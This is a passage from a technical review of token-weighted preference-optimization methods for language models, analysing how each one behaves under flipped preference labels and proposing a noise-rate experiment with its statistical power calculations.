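Suppose Canberra has a probability of 0.30 at this point in good responses and 0.10 in bad ones. If the two models learned these probabilities exactly, its weight would be 3.0 with a correct label and 0.33 with a flipped one. If they instead learned from data with 20% random flips, their probabilities would be 0.26 and 0.14, and the weights would be 1.86 and 0.54. A flip would then reduce the weight by a factor of 3.4 instead of 9. The protection would disappear if half the relevant labels were wrong, and beyond that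 point flipped labels would get more weight than correct ones.

The paper builds the two models in three ways. The first fine-tunes them separately on the chosen and rejected responses. The second trains both with DPO, one on the original pairs and the other on the same pairs with every label reversed. The third prompts the starting model to act as a harmless or harmful assistant. The third method doesn't use labels to build the models, so flipped labels can't distort its token scores, although they still invert the weights calculated from those scores. It was also the least effective of the three. With LLaMA2-7B on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, it won 49.4% of comparisons with DPO, while the second won 79.3%.

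In the appendix, the researchers tested wrong labels directly by swapping the responses in 20% of the training pairs. The arrows show the change from no added swaps to 20%.

| Method | Safe responses (%) | Harm score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 → 65.2 | 5.6 → 6.8 | 7.9 → 7.4 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6 → 84.7 | 3.2 → 3.9 | 7.8 → 7.6 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7 → 93.2 | 0.1 → 0.8 | 8.0 → 7.8 |

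The better version of TIS-DPO lost 3.5 points of safety, while DPO lost 9.2. But the share of unsafe responses roughly doubled under TIS-DPO, from 3.3% to 6.8%, and rose by only about a third under DPO. The harm and helpfulness scores, which aren't capped at 100% as safety is, also worsened less under TIS-DPO, so it does seem more robust than DPO.

It is hard to judge how much more, because the paper doesn't state whether π⁺ and π⁻ were also trained on the flipped data. If they were trained on the original labels, the weights gave the policy information about which labels were wrong, which no developer with a noisy dataset would have.

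The paper's random-weight control is also less informative than it looks. With random weights, only 21% of responses were safe, compared with 74.9% when every token had the same weight. But the paper describes the random weights as numbers between the two limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If that description is literally correct, about a quarter of the weights would be negative and train the model in the wrong direction on those tokens.

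### Content of the two responses

OTPO, from Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, gives more weight to tokens that have a close counterpart in the other response. The idea is that both responses are likely to include whatever is most relevant to the question. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move weight from the tokens of one response to those of the other, where moving it between dissimilar tokens costs more. If Γ_ij is the amount that moves between token i of the chosen response and token j of the rejected one, then

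weight of token i = τ · Σ_j Γ_ij / (sum of all Γ)

where τ is the number of tokens in the shorter response. The weights of the rejected tokens use the same formula with the sum over i.

Take just two tokens from each response, and suppose the plan moves these amounts:

| | Sydney | largest |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| compromise | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The total is 1.4 and τ is 2, so Canberra and Sydney each get a weight of 2 × 1.0/1.4, or 1.43, and "compromise" gets 0.57. Flipping the label swaps the rows and columns of the table but leaves every token's weight unchanged. OTPO would therefore push Canberra down with the same above-average weight it should have used to push it up.

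When the two responses share words in similar contexts, training raises the probability of those words in one response and lowers it in the other, so the updates mostly cancel. The label therefore has little effect on these words, whether it is correct or flipped. Canberra and Sydney fill the same role but are different words, so their updates don't cancel this way.

In the main experiments, OTPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.6 to 10.9% higher than DPO's. For each prompt, Li and colleagues sampled 5 or 10 responses from the model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They added no flipped labels in these experiments.

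AttentionPO, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, asks the starting model to judge which of the two responses is better. It then measures the model's attention from its one-token verdict to each response token, meaning how strongly that token feeds into the computation of the verdict. The prompt doesn't reveal the label, and the model judges the pair in both orders, so the attention values are the same whether or not the label is flipped. Each token's weight is

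weight = |y| · a_t

where a_t is the token's share of the attention within its response. The average weight is therefore 1, as in DPO.

Some weights are far above average. In the chosen responses for Llama-3-8B-Base, which averaged 269 tokens, the top token held an average of 12% of the response's weight, so it typically had something like 33 times its DPO weight. Words such as "True", "No" and "Positive" had some of the highest weights. On a yes-or-no question, a label would therefore have a very strong effect on the answer itself, whether the label was flipped or correct.

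AttentionPO also discards information that could help with wrong labels. The model judges which response is better, but the method uses only the attention behind that verdict. A verdict that contradicts the label in both orders of the responses would be a reason to doubt the label. The main experiments trained on AI-labelled data from UltraFeedback and its prompts, as ConfPO's did, and added no flipped labels.

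### Gradient agreement

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, start from the observation that a rejected response usually contains a lot of good material. Their method reduces the penalty on a rejected token if lowering its probability would work against learning the chosen responses. To find such tokens, it takes the dot product of the token's gradient with two other gradients, one from the paired chosen response and one averaged over all the chosen responses in the dataset. The larger result is the token's score s_t, and its weight is

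w_t = σ( −s_t / largest |s| in the response )

Tokens in the chosen response have a weight of 1. The ratio inside σ lies between −1 and 1, so every token in the rejected response has a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the rejected tokens that conflict most with the chosen responses get a smaller penalty than in DPO.

With a correct label, "Sydney" might have a ratio of −0.8 and a weight of 0.69, while a harmless phrase in the same response might have a ratio of 0.8 and a weight of 0.31. If the label is flipped, the Sydney response becomes the chosen one and all its tokens get a weight of 1, while the weight of "Canberra" falls from 1 to between 0.27 and 0.73. Compared with DPO, GAW-PO roughly halves the wrong penalty on the better response but still pushes the model towards the worse response at full strength. It also roughly halves the correct penalty when the label is right, so the rule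 itself does not favour correct labels.

The average over the dataset could provide some protection against wrong labels, since most chosen responses are better. But in the experiments, the paired response gave the larger score for 79% of rejected tokens. In a flipped pair, comparison with the paired response protects tokens that agree with the worse response.

GAW-PO also limits the influence of low-confidence tokens on the chosen response's gradient. The gradient at the logits grows with 1 − p, so Dutulescu and colleagues divide each chosen token's gradient by 2(1 − p). They want the result to represent the whole response and not just its most surprising tokens, which ConfPO would keep.

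The comparison used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, trained on about 209,000 pairs and tested on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and factual knowledge. GAW-PO averaged 42.0%, TIS-DPO 41.3% and DPO 41.0%. AAO, which lowers the weight of tokens with a close match in the other response, averaged 40.5%. However, GAW-PO used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and DPO used 2 × 10⁻⁶, so its one-point lead over DPO may not come from the weights.

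A second experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and varied β. The methods performed similarly at larger values, but at β = 0.002 DPO lost almost all of its performance while GAW-PO averaged 47.8%. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 averaged 45.7%, and random weights averaged 44.5%. Most of the stability therefore came from penalising rejected responses less. Choosing which tokens to penalise added 2.1 points, more than half of which came from one coding benchmark. None of the experiments included deliberately flipped labels.

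### How the methods compare

In the table, the cost is what each method adds to an ordinary preference-training run.

| Method | Signal | Extra cost | Does a flipped label change the weights? | Test with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | Token probability | Almost none | No | None |
| PORT | Ranks of token probabilities | Ranking the tokens in each batch | Yes | 20–40% of labels |
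| Selective-DPO | Difference between reference and policy | Running a stronger reference model | Yes | None |
| SePO | Rewards from a DPO-trained oracle | Training the oracle and scoring the data, offset by faster policy training | Yes | None in the main experiments |
| TIS-DPO | Difference between two contrasting models | About two more training runs, or none with prompted models | Yes, except that prompted models give the same token scores | 20% of pairs |
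| OTPO | Similarity between the responses' tokens | Solving a transport problem for each pair | No | None in the main experiments |
| AttentionPO | Attention while judging the pair | Two forward passes per pair | No | None in the main experiments |
| GAW-PO | Agreement with chosen responses' gradients | About 1.5 training runs, once per dataset | Yes | None |

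## How the weakness can be tested

ConfPO's published scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 come from models trained on preference labels of unknown quality. To measure how much wrong labels hurt performance, an experimenter has to control what fraction of the labels are wrong.

### What AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts from five datasets. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced its length-controlled win rate. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the length correction as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the effect of length removed. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena, a site where people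 vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

Answer length still has some influence on length-controlled win rates. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the answer length requested in the instructions to one Llama-3-8B model, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29%. Flipped labels could also change answer length if the better responses in a dataset tend to be longer, so a noise test should report answer length at every noise rate.

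An automated pipeline selected the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard v0.1 from crowdsourced data. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the benchmark is meant to separate models clearly and agree with human preferences. The paper reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, at a cost of $20 per evaluation. Agreement on the ranking of many different models is weak evidence that a benchmark can show which of two versions of the same model is better when their scores differ by two points.

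Both benchmarks also give only one score per trained model, at whatever noise rate the training data had, so the published scores can't show which method wrong labels hurt more. On Mistral-Base, ConfPO's length-controlled win rate was 28.9% and SimPO's was 27.1%. If perfect labels would have given 33% and 29%, wrong labels lowered ConfPO's win rate by 4.1 points and SimPO's by only 1.9. If perfect labels would have given 29.5% and 29%, ConfPO lost only 0.6 points and was the more robust method.

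A wrong label can even raise the benchmark score. The Base models trained on labels from GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo judged their answers. If GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both rate confident answers above correct ones, a policy that learns this preference from the labels will score well.

Researchers still used AlpacaEval 2 in 2026, though not always in its original form. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) used its prompts but compared each method's answers with those of a model they had trained with DPO. Their main results cover six other prompt sets but not Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also leave out of their main results. The papers don't share a replacement for Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues rely on safety prompts, Zhu and colleagues combine a reward model with a judge and a safety classifier, and Wu and colleagues study token pruning on tasks with correct answers.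 These papers are too few to show how widely other researchers still use Arena-Hard.

Measuring a model's win rate against a DPO model makes small differences easier to see, because 50% means no difference. In a noise test, though, the DPO model has to stay the same at every noise rate. If it is also trained on flipped labels, both models can get worse while the win rate stays at 50%.

### Flipping labels on purpose

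In the usual noise test, researchers flip a known share of the training labels, retrain every method on the altered data and leave the test data unchanged. The baselines need retraining too, but Nguyen and colleagues evidently didn't retrain them when they tested TBPO.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, suggests that most real annotation noise rates fall between 5 and 20%, while other papers often cite 20 to 40%. A useful test would include rates from both ranges.

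Labels that are already wrong in the dataset are harder to deal with. One solution, used by Gao and colleagues, is to relabel every pair with a large reward model before flipping any labels. Measured against that model's labels, the noise rate is then zero until the experimenter starts flipping them.

### What each evaluator can miss

A reward model used as the standard of quality is usually called a gold reward model. It scores each response separately, so evaluators don't need a second response for comparison and can detect small changes. But a policy can learn to produce features that the reward model overrates. The scores also have no natural unit, so it is hard to judge whether a drop of 0.5 is serious. If the same reward model relabelled the training data, its scores show how well the policy learned that model's preferences despite the flipped labels. A test of label noise has to measure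 this, but people may not share the reward model's preferences.

A judge model compares whole answers, and the result can depend heavily on the judge. Cho and colleagues checked some of their results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge. On the Vicuna prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 76.9% with the main judge and 61.3% with Claude. ROPO's fell from 71.9% to 55.0%. PLC-DPO stayed ahead of ROPO, but both methods' leads over DPO shrank by more than half. rDPO went from slightly ahead of DPO, at 55.0%, to slightly behind, at 48.8%.

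Zhu and colleagues counted only verdicts that held in both answer orders and left out ties. This removes the effect of answer order but can hide damage from label noise. For example, the win rate is 60% with 54 wins, 36 losses and 10 ties, but also with 24 wins, 16 losses and 60 ties, where most answers are no better than the starting model's. Randomly flipped labels shrink the average update, so they could plausibly increase ties without changing the win rate. Researchers should therefore report the number of ties.

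Safety classifiers measure something narrower, but their results can also conflict. Liu and colleagues ran two of them on the same responses from Pythia-2.8B after DPO training. With no added flips, MD-Judge marked 57.1% as unsafe and Nemotron Safety Guard marked 19.2%. With 10% of labels flipped, MD-Judge's figure rose to 60.8% and Nemotron's fell to 17.4%, while the judge's win rate improved slightly. The smallest nonzero rate in these results, 0.13%, implies about 800 responses per score, so changes of this size could be due to chance. With 30% flipped, all three measures were worse than with no added flips.

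A classifier will also pass a model that refuses harmless requests, or one that goes off topic, as PORT's model did in the example about the river. Liu and colleagues tested for excessive refusal separately, using OR-Bench.

### Where the wrong labels fall

Uniform label flips are the easiest kind to correct. If the noise rate is known, rDPO removes their average effect. Uniform flips also affect pairs with an obvious winner, where a reasonably good policy will favor the better response strongly enough for methods such as ROPO to discount the wrong label.

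Flips on close pairs are harder to spot. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a clear winner and half are close. If 20% of labels flip at random, the expected update at zero margin falls to 60% of its size with clean labels in each half. If all the flips fall on close pairs, 40% of those labels are wrong and their update falls to 20%, while the update from the clear pairs is unchanged. The measured damage would then be small in an evaluation with mostly clear cases but large in one that tests fine distinctions.

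Clustered flips don't necessarily do more harm than uniform ones, because swapping two responses of nearly equal quality does less damage. In Zhu and colleagues' safety test with 40% noise, DPO's share of safe responses was 0.38 whether the flips were uniform or concentrated on close pairs. For each of the seven methods designed to handle unreliable data, including PORT, the share was 0.03 or 0.04 lower when the flips were concentrated on close pairs. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that clustered flips are harder to correct.

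An experimenter can also test the worst case by choosing which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* scores each pair by how much flipping its label would shift its gradient. For the simple policies in that paper, the score is β times the distance between the two responses' feature vectors, so researchers can compute it before training without knowing which label is right. A similar test of ConfPO would flip the labels of the pairs whose updates grow most when only the selected tokens count. By the earlier arithmetic, these would be pairs of responses that are predictable except in a few places.

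Flipping labels can't imitate a local error, such as a wrong date in the better response, because the preference label is still correct in that case. To test these errors, researchers could insert false statements into chosen responses and count how often the trained model repeats them. They should include both statements to which the policy assigns low probability and common misconceptions to which it assigns high probability. ConfPO should reinforce the low-probability errors more than the misconceptions.

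### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that trains ConfPO, or another method that selects low-confidence tokens, at several noise rates. Yoon and colleagues compared different selections at a single, unknown noise rate. Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues varied the noise rate, but none of the methods they compared selects tokens by confidence. The missing experiment would combine the two designs by training each of these versions with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% of labels flipped:

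| Tokens in the loss | Purpose |
|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | Measures the damage from flips without selection |
| Low-confidence (ConfPO) | Shows whether selection adds to the damage |
| High-confidence | Shows whether the opposite selection reduces it |
| Random, in the same number as ConfPO | Shows whether training on fewer tokens is enough to cause the effect |

Each of the 20 combinations needs its own search for β, γ and the learning rate. Selecting tokens changes the size of the updates, so a learning rate that suits SimPO may be too high for ConfPO, and the best settings with clean labels may be poor at 40% noise. Yoon and colleagues searched three values of β and six of γ, and their final learning rates ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. Trying all 18 pairs of β and γ with three learning rates would take 54 runs per combination, or 1,080 in total. A first experiment could compare only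 SimPO and ConfPO at 0 and 30% flips, which would take 216 runs.

The results also depend on how the best settings are chosen. An experimenter could choose them using clean labels, which would show how robust a method can be at its best. A developer with noisy data would have to use noisy labels, so testing that way shows what a developer is likely to get. Either choice is fair if it is the same for every version.

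After tuning, the experimenter would train each combination with several random seeds. Each seed should set a new data order and a new choice of pairs to flip, and all four versions should share both so that none gets more harmful flips than another by chance.

Benchmark scores alone wouldn't explain a difference, so the experiment should also record how much of the gradient comes from flipped pairs. Liu and colleagues logged something close to this, the share of the squared gradient size that came from the top 30% of pairs in each batch. They did not separate flipped pairs from hard ones in that measurement, but an experimenter who made the flips knows which is which. With g_i as the gradient from pair i, the flipped pairs' share is

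F = Σ_flipped ‖g_i‖² / Σ_all ‖g_i‖²

If F is consistently higher with ConfPO than with SimPO, selection causes relative amplification. Measuring F takes a separate backward pass for each pair, so sampling a few hundred pairs at several points in training would be more practical than using the full dataset. F ignores direction, so it would also help to record the dot product between the total gradients of the flipped and unflipped pairs. A more negative value means that the two gradients oppose each other more strongly.

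### Measuring the extra damage

Write S_low(ε) for the score of the model trained on low-confidence tokens at noise rate ε, and S_all(ε) for the score of the one trained on all tokens. The extra damage from selection is

D = [S_low(0) − S_low(ε)] − [S_all(0) − S_all(ε)]

The first bracket is the drop in ConfPO's score caused by noise, and the second is the drop in SimPO's. If ConfPO drops from 29 to 24 and SimPO drops from 27 to 23, D is 1 point. In this case, selection made the noise slightly more harmful, but ConfPO still scores higher at that noise rate. D measures the weakness, but a developer choosing between the methods can use S_low(ε) − S_all(ε).

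Comparing only the noisy scores would not separate the effect of selection on clean data from its effect on wrong labels. The paper on label-flip attacks makes a similar separation when it divides a defence's error into the bias the defence causes with clean labels and the effect of the flips that get past it.

A method that gains more from training can also lose more to label noise. Before preference training, Mistral-Base had a length-controlled win rate of 4.8%, so SimPO gained about 22 points and ConfPO about 24. If noise removed a fifth of each gain, D would be about 0.4 points even though both methods lost the same proportion. The effect is small here but would be larger for methods with very different gains. Reporting the share of each gain that remains under noise would avoid this problem.

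### How precise the answer would be

D combines four scores, and each has its own error. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of D is

√(1.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 3 points

The measured effect would then have to be at least about 6 points to be clearly different from zero. If the true effect were exactly 6, the experiment would still miss it about half the time. In Liang and colleagues' tests with 40% of labels flipped, DPO's scores on the dialogue datasets fell by 4 to 8 points in total, so selection would have to roughly double that drop for the experiment to detect it. A result near zero would therefore be only weak evidence that selection does no harm.

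The figure of 1.5 is also optimistic because it leaves out the differences between training runs. It is close to the errors that Yoon and colleagues report for AlpacaEval 2, which are about what chance variation among prompts would produce. For a win rate of 27% on 805 prompts, that variation gives an error of √(0.27 × 0.73 / 805), or 1.6 points. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 win rates had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.8 points across three seeds.

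Using the same prompts for all four models reduces the standard error of D, because a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, and much of that shared error cancels. If the models' errors have a correlation of r, the standard error falls from 3 points to 3√(1 − r), which is 2.1 points for r = 0.5 and 1.5 points for r = 0.75. Researchers can estimate the standard error from the data without guessing r. For the raw win rate, they can calculate D separately for each prompt and measure how much it varies. For the length-controlled rate, they can resample the prompts many times, refit the regression each time, and measure how much D varies across the resamples.

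Averaging over more seeds reduces the error from variation between training runs. The next table assumes a prompt error of 1.5 points per score with 805 prompts, a correlation of 0.75, and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

| Prompts | Runs per combination | Standard error of D | Smallest clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | 1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 805 | 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 805 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
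| 4,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Going from one run to five helps a lot, but beyond five the prompts become the main limit. Yoon and colleagues also sampled their AlpacaEval answers at temperatures from 0.5 to 0.9, so the same model would give different answers on a second attempt. Averaging the scores of several answers per prompt would reduce that variation without extra training.

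Testing intermediate noise rates is mainly useful for showing whether the damage grows in a straight line or rises sharply beyond some point. It adds little precision, because even if the growth is linear, fitting a line through all five rates reduces the standard error at 40% noise by only about a tenth compared with using 0 and 40% alone.

Running all 20 combinations five times would produce 100 models, and scoring them at Arena-Hard's published price would cost $2,000. Most of the cost would come from tuning and training, so it makes sense to start with SimPO and ConfPO at two noise rates and add the other versions if D is large.
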